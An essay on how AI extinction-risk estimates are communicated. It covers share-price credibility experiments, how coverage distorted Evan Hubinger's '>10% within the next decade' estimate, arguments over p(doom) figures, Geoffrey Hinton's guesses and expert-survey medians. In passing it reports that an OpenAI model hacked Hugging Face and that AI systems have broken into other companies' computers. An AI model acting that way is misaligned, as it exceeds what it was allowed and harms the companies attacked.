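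Format affected the adviser's credibility only when the stated probability was low. If the shares rose, the adviser who had said "about a 20% chance" was rated more credible than the one who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations (d = 0.96). A gap of that size puts the average rating for "about a 20% chance" above about 83% of the ratings for "unlikely". If the shares fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was rated more credible (d = 0.80). For "likely" and "about a 70% chance", format made no significant difference whether the shares rose or fell.

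The second experiment repeated the first with 601 people, using 25% and 75% in place of 20% and 70%. Again, the number did better when the low-probability rise happened (d = 0.80), and "unlikely" did better when it did not (d = 0.46). The second gap was smaller by almost half than in the first experiment. First estimates from small samples are often too large, so the larger study is the better guide to the size of the effect.

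These results are strong evidence against a general preference for numbers. They also suggest that a forecaster who gives a low number, such as 20%, gets less blame if the event happens and less credit if it does not. Accurate advisers were usually far more credible than inaccurate ones, but Collins and Mandel note one exception in their first experiment. When the adviser had given a low percentage, the outcome made little difference to the adviser's credibility.

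A forecaster who cares only about reputation would therefore do better to say "unlikely" than to give a number, because low-probability events usually do not happen. An event given a well-calibrated 20% forecast happens one time in five. Weighting the two gaps in the first experiment accordingly gives 0.2 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.80 = −0.45, so a forecaster who gives the number would on average be rated about 0.45 standard deviations below one who says "unlikely". The same calculation for the second experiment, with 25%, gives −0.15. These figures are rough, since the two gaps come from separate groups of people, but they run against the advice of Jenkins and colleagues, who considered only cases in which the event happened and recommended using numbers for unlikely events "wherever possible".

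The two sets of studies also defined credibility slightly differently. Jenkins and colleagues averaged trust and perceived knowledge. Collins and Mandel combined trust in the adviser with how accurate the forecast seemed and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved. Collins and Mandel's scores therefore mix opinions of the forecast with opinions of the source, and a score for trust alone might show smaller gaps. They also measured credibility only after the outcome, because they doubted that people could sensibly judge an adviser from a single sentence, so their experiments can rank the formats but cannot show whether any adviser gained or lost credibility.

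### Implied advice and measured accuracy

Collins and Mandel think that directionality affects credibility because people take it as implied advice. An adviser who calls a rise in a share's price "unlikely" seems to be recommending against buying it. One who gives the rise a 25% chance could be recommending for or against, especially if most shares have a lower chance than that. Audiences may then judge whether the advice turned out well rather than whether the probability was a good estimate.

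To test this, participants in the second experiment also rated, before the outcome, how clearly the forecast communicated the probability and how clearly it communicated a recommendation, each from 0 to 10. "Unlikely" scored higher for its recommendation than for its probability (d = 0.46), while "about a 25% chance" scored higher for its probability (d = 0.48). According to the paper's discussion, "about a 25% chance" also gave a less clear recommendation than "unlikely" did. At high probabilities, words and numbers communicated a recommendation to buy about equally clearly.

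They then gave each participant an advice score. This was the clarity rating, counted as positive if the more probable outcome had happened and negative if it had not. Someone who rated the recommendation 8 for clarity would score +8 if the forecast came good and −8 if it didn't, while someone who rated it 2 would score +2 or −2. The advice score had a correlation of 0.60 with the adviser's credibility. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.)

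The rival measure was the forecast's error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. If an adviser gives a 25% chance that the shares will rise, the error is 0.75 if they rise and 0.25 if they fall. For forecasts in words, the researchers used the percentage each participant assigned to the word.

| What they correlated with credibility | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Error alone | −0.40 | −0.26 |
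| Error, with the advice score held constant | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Advice score, with the error held constant | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Forecasts with larger errors were rated less credible, but this relation disappeared once Collins and Mandel controlled for the advice score. The advice score still predicted credibility after they controlled for the error, particularly for forecasts given in words. Even when people rated how *accurate* the forecast had been, their ratings were more closely related to the implied advice than to the error.

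This reflects less badly on audiences than it seems to, because every numerical forecast was either 25% or 75%. The error could therefore only be 0.25 or 0.75, depending only on whether the more probable outcome had happened. The advice score contains the same information, multiplied by clarity. The test shows that a hit or a miss affected the adviser's standing more when the advice had seemed clear. It doesn't show whether people would notice that a 40% forecast of something that then happened was better than a 10% forecast, because nobody judged forecasts like those.

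The researchers also considered a simpler explanation. If people took "unlikely" to mean much less than 25%, they could reasonably find it more wrong than "25%" when the shares rose and more right when they fell. But participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, well above 25%. That average is strange, because people in the flood study put the word at about 19%. Some participants may have given the probability that the shares would *not* rise, and if so, the check does little to rule out the simpler explanation.

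Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested the effect of direction more directly by comparing phrases of similar probability but opposite direction. They found that forecasters were less credible when the direction of their phrase clashed with the outcome, whether the more or the less probable outcome happened. A poster on the work with improbable outcomes (Jenkins and Harris, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*) reports that, among 436 people, a forecaster who had said there was "a good chance" of a flood lost more credibility when none came than one who had said it was "not entirely definite". For low probabilities, where the phrases were "doubtful" and "a small chance", the clash made the forecast seem less correct but had no significant effect on credibility. The researchers suggest that "a small chance" may not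 point clearly in either direction. Wording seems to affect a forecaster's credibility less reliably at the low probabilities that most AI risk estimates involve.

### Where AI forecasts fall

The share-price experiments sort forecasts by whether the probability was low or high and whether the event happened. Forecasts about AI can be sorted the same way.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
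|---|---|---|
| Low probability | The number did better than "unlikely" (d = 0.96 and 0.80). AI example: forecasters gave a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. | "Unlikely" did better than the number (d = 0.80 and 0.46). AI example: a researcher gives "a 10% chance of extinction" by 2036, and humanity survives. |
| High probability | Format made no difference. AI example: Dario Amodei's 75% chance that things go "really, really well", if they do. | Format made no difference. AI example: Paul Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", and they build it and keep control. |

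The researcher who gave a 10% chance of extinction is in the top right cell, where giving a number did worse than saying "unlikely". By analogy, a colleague who had said in 2026 that extinction was "unlikely" would have the better reputation after an uneventful decade, even if both had meant 10%. Giving a number protects a forecaster's reputation when an improbable event happens, but not when that event is extinction, because nobody would be left to judge the forecast. It could still help someone who forecast a disaster that people survived, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack.

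Amodei gave a 75% chance of a good outcome and a 25% chance of a bad one, so his forecast could go in either of two cells. If things go well, a listener who remembers the 25% will put him in the top right cell, while one who remembers the 75% will put him in the bottom left, among forecasters whose likelier outcome came about. Speakers can therefore change a forecast's direction and still use numbers by naming the other outcome. In the climate experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, only 39% of people thought that a "likely" chance of warming *not* reaching 3°C focused on warming reaching that level. "A 90% chance that humanity survives AI" would presumably also point away from extinction.

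High probabilities also have an advantage before anyone knows the outcome. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, showed 389 policymakers forecasts with a 5% and a 95% chance of various rises in temperature. The policymakers found the 5% forecasts less credible (d = 0.28), and the gap was larger (d = 0.59) among 201 doctors who judged 2.5% and 97.5% estimates of a treatment's effect. In some versions the low and high figures described the same forecast, since a 5% chance that the temperature rises by 3.8°F or less is equivalent to a 95% chance that it rises by more. The researchers suspect that people judge whether the event is believable, because that is easier than judging whether the probability is. If so, people may find "a 10% chance of extinction" less credible than "a 90% chance of survival".

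However, few people worried about AI would want to phrase it that way, because the wording that best protects a forecaster's reputation if nothing happens for a decade also leads the audience to think there is little to worry about. The landslide game shows why that could be bad advice. Evacuating was the better choice at any probability above 7%, but the word "unlikely" led people to stay. A safeguard that costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 1%, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% has good reason to use words that make people act.

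Some phrases point both ways. In Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", "very low" directs attention away from a catastrophe and "not negligible" directs it back. Juanchich and colleagues call a similar construction for climate reports ("it is unlikely but there is a small probability") cumbersome but worth considering. These studies did not test how people judge such a phrase after the event.

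The poor result for mixed formats also needs careful interpretation, because "unlikely (20% likelihood)" combines a negative word with a positive number. Amodei's 2023 remark about "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%" doesn't have this conflict, since "a risk" also points towards the danger. Jenkins and colleagues predicted that a positive phrase such as "a chance" would do about as well as a number if the event happened. By the same logic, it should do as badly as a number if the event does not happen.

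### Differences between a share tip and an AI forecast

None of the studies described here in detail exactly matches the AI case, in which something terrible is given a low probability and then does not happen. Jenkins and colleagues used terrible events, but the events always happened. Collins and Mandel included cases where the event did not happen, but the event was a profit. They suspect that directionality would matter even more if lives were at stake, but raise this as a suggestion for future research. The nearest match is the second experiment by Jenkins and Harris, on outcomes that forecasters had called probable. It supports the idea that forecasters lose credibility when the direction of their wording clashes with the outcome, even if the forecast was, by ordinary standards, right.

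The invented adviser's "accurate" forecast also had a vivid outcome. The shares fell substantially, rather than just failing to rise, and participants read that staying out had saved them money. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would include no such moment. A forecast with no date may never belong in the right-hand column, because its supporters can always say that the danger lies ahead.

Participants learned the outcome within minutes, and in the second share-price experiment the researchers reminded them of the forecast first. After ten years, few people will recall whether someone said "10%" or "unlikely". Some people later treated the 2016 election forecasts as definite predictions. If an audience likewise remembers "a 10% chance of extinction" as "AI will kill us all", the speaker will seem to have been confident and wrong. A researcher who said "extinction is unlikely" runs less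 risk of this, since a listener who forgets the details would probably remember the reassurance. Fading memory could therefore widen the gap between the two formats, or erase it if people forget both forecasts.

Each participant judged a stranger on one forecast. The best-known AI forecasters have long public records, and restate and revise their estimates as the technology changes. People who already trust Geoffrey Hinton have many reasons to do so besides his 10–20% estimate, so a decade without a catastrophe should reduce their trust less than one bad share tip reduced participants' trust in an adviser they knew nothing else about. People who already distrust him may treat survival as proof that they were right, however he worded his estimate.

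The adviser in the share-price story also gave no explicit recommendation, so participants had to infer one from the wording. AI forecasters often say what they want done, as when a researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction and calls for a slowdown. Listeners may later judge that researcher on whether the slowdown seems to have been worthwhile, and the format of the probability would then matter less. Collins and Mandel recommend separating the forecast from the advice, using numbers for the first and a reasoned argument for the second. That would at least let an audience reject a policy without concluding that the probability was wrong.

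Whether a low number points towards or away from an event depends on what people expected beforehand. Collins and Mandel point out that a 20% chance of a big gain can sound encouraging if most shares have a much smaller one. Human extinction has never happened, and many listeners will start from a probability close to zero. To them, "10%" is likely to sound like a warning more clearly than "20%" sounded like advice to buy. A clearer warning should bring the forecaster more blame if nothing happens. Giving a number instead of saying "unlikely" could then hurt the forecaster's credibility even more than it did in the share-price experiments, where people were unsure what a low percentage implied they should do.

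## Single percentages from individual experts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another researcher at the company, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", but gave no probability.

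Hubinger's post specified an event, a lower limit and a ten-year horizon. Many people who repeated it changed at least one of these.

### How others repeated the estimate

Some news organizations kept the estimate intact. Fortune (2026) quoted it as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included both the lower limit and the ten-year period in its headline. Its subheading included a joke that the risk was slightly lower than the Jets' chances of making the 2026 football playoffs, which makes sense only if "more than 10%" means a specific number.

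Other coverage omitted part of the estimate. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept "more than" but left out the ten-year timeframe. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the timeframe but left out "more than". Maxwell's opening sentence also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that does not appear in Hubinger's post, which the article reproduces.

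Retellings often shortened the time horizon. The introduction to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade", although the body of the article has "within the next decade". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) wrote "over 10% this decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted the post accurately, then restated its estimate as "a one in ten chance" and, two paragraphs later, as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030".

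A few writers attributed the estimate to the wrong person. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon, though the summary below it correctly names Hubinger. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), also attributes the estimate of over 10% to Coxon.

The 2030 date probably came from Coxon's "end of the decade", since anyone who opened Hubinger's reply would also have seen Coxon's post. Axios printed the two posts one after the other, under an opening line about AI destroying humans "this decade". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was unusual in pointing out that Hubinger's period was longer than Coxon's.

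### How the changes affect later judgments

Hubinger's forecast used the phrase "within the next decade", which runs until September 2036. Replacing that with "by 2030" ends the forecast about six years earlier and makes the claim much stronger, because it assigns the same risk to a shorter period. The table assumes a total risk of exactly 10%, spread evenly over the period.

| Deadline | Forecast ends | Risk per year | Risk over ten years at that rate |
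|---|---|---|---|
| "Within the next decade" | September 2036 | 1.05% | 10% |
| "By 2030", if that includes 2030 | End of December 2030 | 2.4% | 22% |
| "By 2030", if it does not | End of December 2029 | 3.1% | 27% |

Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly over time. He might place most of the danger before 2030 if he expects superintelligence in 2028, or almost none of it if he expects superintelligence in 2034. Either way, readers of the shortened version could declare him wrong on 1 January 2030, even though his actual forecast would have more than six and a half years left. He could have made this mistake less likely by writing "by September 2036", because "decade" can mean either the next ten years or the 2020s.

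Turning "more than 10%" into "one in ten" would probably help his reputation. Suppose his private figure is 40%. A listener who starts out equally confident in that figure and a rival's 0.1% should have 37.5% confidence in the 40% figure after ten years without extinction. If the listener remembers his figure as 10%, confidence in it should fall only to 47%. The change also makes the forecast possible to score, because an estimate with only one bound can't be scored.

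The CBS headline gave no time horizon, so a reader who saw only the headline might not know, even in 2060, whether the period the estimate covered had ended.

The added condition also weakens the claim, though less obviously. Hubinger's figure covers every future he thinks possible, including those in which companies adopt good safeguards, so his figure for a future without them would presumably be higher. With the condition, his estimate also couldn't be judged if companies did adopt the safeguards.

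Even the accurate headlines are ambiguous. "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" might literally mean a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does. The wording follows the post, where "it" comes right after a sentence about what AI "could" do. Most readers took Hubinger to mean that AI would actually kill everyone, and they will surely judge him on that reading.

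### Reactions to the warning and to the number

Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. The sentences that reporters quoted from it contain no percentage, so it evidently got attention without one. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the reach of the warnings to timing, because people outside the industry were more willing to listen after a year of AI breakthroughs and an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked the company Hugging Face. Harford also suspects the timing, or perhaps Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

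Some of the hostility had little to do with the number. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treats the posts as a confession and objects that Anthropic's employees keep building something they say could kill everyone. He makes the same complaint about Marks, who gave no figure, so Hubinger would hardly have avoided it by writing "a serious risk".

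Supporters could agree with the warning without using a percentage. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But other writers objected specifically to the 10% figure.

### The argument against giving a number

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

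1. Listeners take a percentage as a sign that the speaker has evidence and a method.
2. Nobody has evidence or a method that could produce a percentage for human extinction by AI.
3. Listeners therefore believe the figure because of who gave it.
4. Experts should warn people without giving figures.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, comes closest to making the whole argument. Gold, a software engineer, says that when non-technical people hear "10%" from someone whose title is "alignment science lead", most assume it is an expert estimate. By contrast, he says, epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. He calls publishing Hubinger's figure "wildly irresponsible".

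Shendruk's main criticism of p(doom), which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign", is that there is no method behind it. The chance of dying in a plane crash comes from more than a century of safety records, and a rain forecast comes from physics and past weather, but there is no comparable basis for estimating the chance of AI extinction. She adds that an agreed formula would not help, because nobody would have anything to put into it.

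The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar argument in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They considered three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, deriving it from a theory, and relying on forecasters' judgment. They argued that the first two are unavailable for extinction caused by AI, and that the third gives governments no good reason to act. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they wrote that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's".

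The estimates have some basis, although critics are right that no data set or theory yields 10% rather than 3%. In the same post, Hubinger cited the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence as a reason for concern, and AI systems have already broken into other companies' computers. An informed person can reasonably become more worried on learning such things, but cannot calculate how much more worried to be.

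Some listeners say their confidence in an estimate comes from the speaker's position. Axios' editors called the Anthropic warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it would be reckless to dismiss them, because the researchers see models that the public does not. Shendruk objects to this reasoning: "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method." As the editors suggest, someone who works with unreleased models probably knows more about what AI can do, but that may not make them better at forecasting extinction. Shendruk cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, and the report on that survey includes a warning that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly.

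Gold also objects that Hubinger left college in 2019 and has less than a decade of professional experience. But if, as he argues, no evidence exists from which anyone could derive a probability, a longer career would not supply it, and Geoffrey Hinton's figure would be no better founded than Hubinger's.

Harford doubts, for a different reason, that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to begin the conversation about what to do, even if the figures are accurate. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form it would take. Much of it went into laptops and game consoles. Someone could likewise be right about a 10% risk of extinction and still have no idea which systems to regulate.

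### The argument for giving one

In a 2024 essay, *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defended putting probabilities on events with no past cases to count. He argued that people already call such events "slightly unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that a number expresses the same kind of judgment more conveniently. Someone who refuses to give a number still has a judgment, but other people have a harder time seeing what it is.

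Gold's own essay is an example. He agrees that AI poses "serious risks" and that people should raise them publicly, so he must think the risk is high enough to justify doing so. But a reader cannot tell whether he puts the chance of extinction at one in a million or one in twenty, or whether he means extinction at all.

Axios reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any guess at p(doom) a wild one, but also says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The comparison sets an upper limit that depends on how likely the listener thinks a nuclear holocaust is. A listener who puts it at 1% will take LeCun to mean well under 1%, while one who puts it at 10% could take him to mean a much higher figure.

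Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has objected to doom predictions more loudly than most. *"Enough predictions"* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called them "hurtful" and said "Enough predictions". Days earlier he had made his own prediction, telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). No data set or theory yields zero any more than it yields 10%, and zero is a far more confident claim because it allows for no possibility of error.

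Alexander also argued that a probability does not indicate how much its author knows. You would give a 50% chance of heads to a coin you know is fair, and also to one you know is biased if you have no idea which way, even though you know much more about the fair coin. If Alexander is right, Hubinger's ">10%" expresses a belief and doesn't imply that there is a method behind it.

This answers only part of the criticism. Gold accepts that technical people can usefully put probabilities on their uncertain beliefs, to compare them and to update them as evidence arrives. He objects to publishing those probabilities for an audience that will mistake them for measurements. An expert can respond by giving the number and saying plainly how little supports it, but that works only if the audience takes in the caveat.

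The form of the number also affects how much an expert discloses. Shendruk's list of p(doom) figures gives ">0%" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and ">95%" for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both give only a lower bound, but Yudkowsky's narrows his estimate to a five-point range. Altman's excludes only zero, so an audience learns about as much from it as from "it's possible".

### Precision and confidence as signs of expertise

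The critics assume that a percentage makes a speaker sound expert. The psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer provide some support for this in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), which found that people take a more precise estimate, such as 11.3 rather than 10, as a sign that the speaker is confident.

Round figures like "more than 10%" or "10–20%" should therefore gain little from this effect, while exact-looking figures should gain more. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, has put p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios. Most people would see little difference between 99% and 99.99%, but the second implies a chance of survival a hundred times smaller.

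The volcano and flood experiments give the critics less support. Before the outcome was known, forecasters who used numbers were no more credible than those who used words. But every forecast came from an expert with recognized methods, so the experiments could not show whether a percentage makes a speaker without such methods seem more authoritative, which is what worries Gold and Shendruk.

Confidence makes speakers more credible until someone exposes a mistake. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses who had testified with more or less confidence. When part of the testimony turned out to be wrong, witnesses who had been confident about that part lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it. A less confident witness could end up more credible than a more confident one.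 Tenney and colleagues concluded that people were judging how well each witness's confidence matched their actual knowledge.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found much the same with advisers. In their first study, confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were inaccurate received low credibility ratings. In the second study, participants either could not check an adviser's accuracy or had to pay to do so, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance record when the adviser sounded more confident.

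Extinction forecasts resemble the situation in the second study because nobody can look up how a speaker's earlier ones turned out. A confident speaker may therefore keep an audience's trust for years without having earned it. If the finding carries over, a confident manner would also make listeners less likely to ask how the speaker arrived at the number.

The courtroom result is harder to apply to someone who gives 10%. Taken literally, that person is 90% confident that there will be no extinction, so they have made no confident mistake if people survive. Yampolskiy would have made one if his figure had a date attached. But an audience may judge confidence by how alarmed the speaker sounded, and could then treat Hubinger, who wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, like the confident witness. This is a guess about how people would react, because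 none of these experiments used low probabilities of disaster.

### Hinton's guesses

Geoffrey Hinton regularly gives a figure and then calls it a guess. The interviews below come from Fortune, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Axios, Harford, and a second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), which covers an interview with the Guardian.

| Source | Event | Horizon | Figure | What he said about the figure |
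|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | AI takes over | None | 10–20% | A "wild guess" |
| Digital Watch | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% | "All just gut feelings" |
| Axios, on CNN, August 2026 | P(doom) | None | 10–20% | "Just making a wild guess" |
| Harford, on the BBC, September 2026 | P(doom) | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate |
| 凤凰网, on the Guardian, October 2026 | Human extinction | The next few decades | 10–20% | He is conveying a serious risk, not predicting |

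Hinton has given the same estimate, 10–20%, for both an AI takeover and human extinction. People could survive a takeover, so the estimate for extinction should normally be lower. He may have changed his mind between interviews, or he may be using one number for a general sense of danger.

Despite his caveats, he seems fairly sure that the risk is well above 1%, though unsure of almost everything else. In the BBC interview he also said that an estimate of only 1% would be silly, according to 凤凰网. In the interview that Fortune reported, he said the probability of a takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. "More than 1%" would express his view better than "10–20%", but it would sound far less alarming.

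By calling the figure a guess, Hinton tells listeners that he has very little evidence for it. This answers Gold's complaint that a probability implies evidence, but people still made that complaint. A month after Hinton said on CNN that such estimates were wild guesses, Huang objected that the figure was not based on science or research and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific, which Hinton had already more or less agreed with.

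Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton answered Huang in October. According to 凤凰网, Hinton said he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car, saying you would not get in if somebody told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

The comparison works only if 10% is roughly right. Every car could roll over, but people still get in because the chance is tiny. Hinton's argument would fail if the risk from AI were one in a million, so he needs listeners to take the number more seriously than the word "guess" suggests. If they do, they can fairly hold him to it later.

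The witness experiments suggest that the caveat should still give him some protection if the number proves wrong, because a speaker who says from the start that a number is a gut feeling claims less confidence in it. But the caveat only helps if listeners remember it, and people who repeat the number may leave it out. The 凤凰网 headline gives the 10–20% without the caveat, and writers repeating Hubinger's much shorter statement dropped even the words "more than".

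### A survey before and after a talk

In March 2026 an audience at Harvard estimated the extinction risk from AI before and after hearing a case for it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

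About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands and the smallest possible rise from the 40–60% band was 20 points. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

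Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Average confidence in their answers also rose slightly across all participants, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest gains among those with little prior knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the changes may partly reflect social pressure, because people had just listened to a speaker argue that the risk was high.

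The survey cannot show whether a percentage persuades people better than a word does. Everyone heard the same talk, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone trusted Soares more or less afterwards. The answer options also combined numbers with verbal labels, such as "unlikely" for the 5–20% band. Hinton's 10–20% fits inside that band, although he gives the figure to show how serious the danger is.

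To test the effect of format, researchers would have to give similar audiences the same talk with only the estimate changed. Some would hear "10%", some "more than 10%", some "a serious risk" and some no estimate. The researchers would then need to ask each audience how knowledgeable and trustworthy the speaker seemed, and ask again years later, once people had seen how things turned out.

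## Medians and averages from expert surveys

Few AI researchers have announced a p(doom), so claims about what "experts" believe usually rest on surveys. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5% to the question of how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

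Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the survey as variations on "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity. But nearly half of the researchers who answered that question gave a chance of 10% or more, and the mean was 16.2%.

### The median and the mean

Suppose nine researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century at 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, or 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by nine, or 14.4%. More than 60% of that sum comes from the one person who said 80%. If that person had said 20%, the mean would have been 7.8% and the median would still have been 5%.

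The median also has a weakness, because it depends only on the middle answer. If the researcher who said 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen only to 15%.

The real survey included a version of the question with a 100-year limit, and the answers had the same median and mean as this invented set. A minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean. The median better describes a typical researcher's answer, but the mean is more useful for deciding what to believe when there is no reason to trust one respondent over another, since the few who said 80% might be right.

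The choice between median and mean also affects how accurate the survey will look later. The median forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if no catastrophe happens and 0.90 if one does, while the mean of 14.4% gets 0.02 and 0.73. If the century passes without a catastrophe, an organizer who publicized the median will look like a better forecaster than one who publicized the mean, even though both figures come from the same answers.

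An uneventful century should also lower the survey's mean more than it would lower one person's estimate of 14.4%. A listener who trusted all 655 people who answered that version equally should give the pessimists less weight after a century of survival. If each person's figure applied equally to the following century, the new average would be (m − m² − s²)/(1 − m), or 8.6%, where m is the old mean (0.144) and s is the standard deviation (0.222), which measures how spread out the answers are. A single forecaster who said 14.4% and was sure of that figure would have no reason to change it.

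A median can stay the same while opinions change. The surveyed researchers also judged the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

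The same survey results can also support opposite headlines. In 2023, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 58% thought there was at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", but in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed no post with them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a different survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023 only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, and wanting a slowdown doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

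### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question, so any difference between the answers should come from the wording or from chance. The shares in the last column come from the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Version of the question | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
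|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about losing control of AI should not have the highest figures. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the general case. Its median was still twice that of the general question, as it had been in 2022. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have given the chance of extinction *if* humans cannot control AI.

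Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no respondent was inconsistent. But anyone who treats the medians as the beliefs of "AI researchers" attributes two inconsistent beliefs to them.

The doubling also makes the difference look larger than it was. The share of people who gave 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the version about control. That took the share past one half, and because many people answer in round numbers, the median jumped from 5% to 10%.

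The answer format also seems to have affected the estimates. For the question about AI's long-run effects, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They also had to assume that the advanced AI would exist, and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction. Both conditions should have raised the mean for "extremely bad" above the 16.2% for extinction, but it was only 9%. Perhaps respondents gave less to the worst outcome because they had four others to fill in.

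Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people had first seen the odds of some very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce this effect, but they accept that such sensitivity is evidence against the accuracy of survey forecasts.

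### Who was asked, about what and by when

In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent people in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

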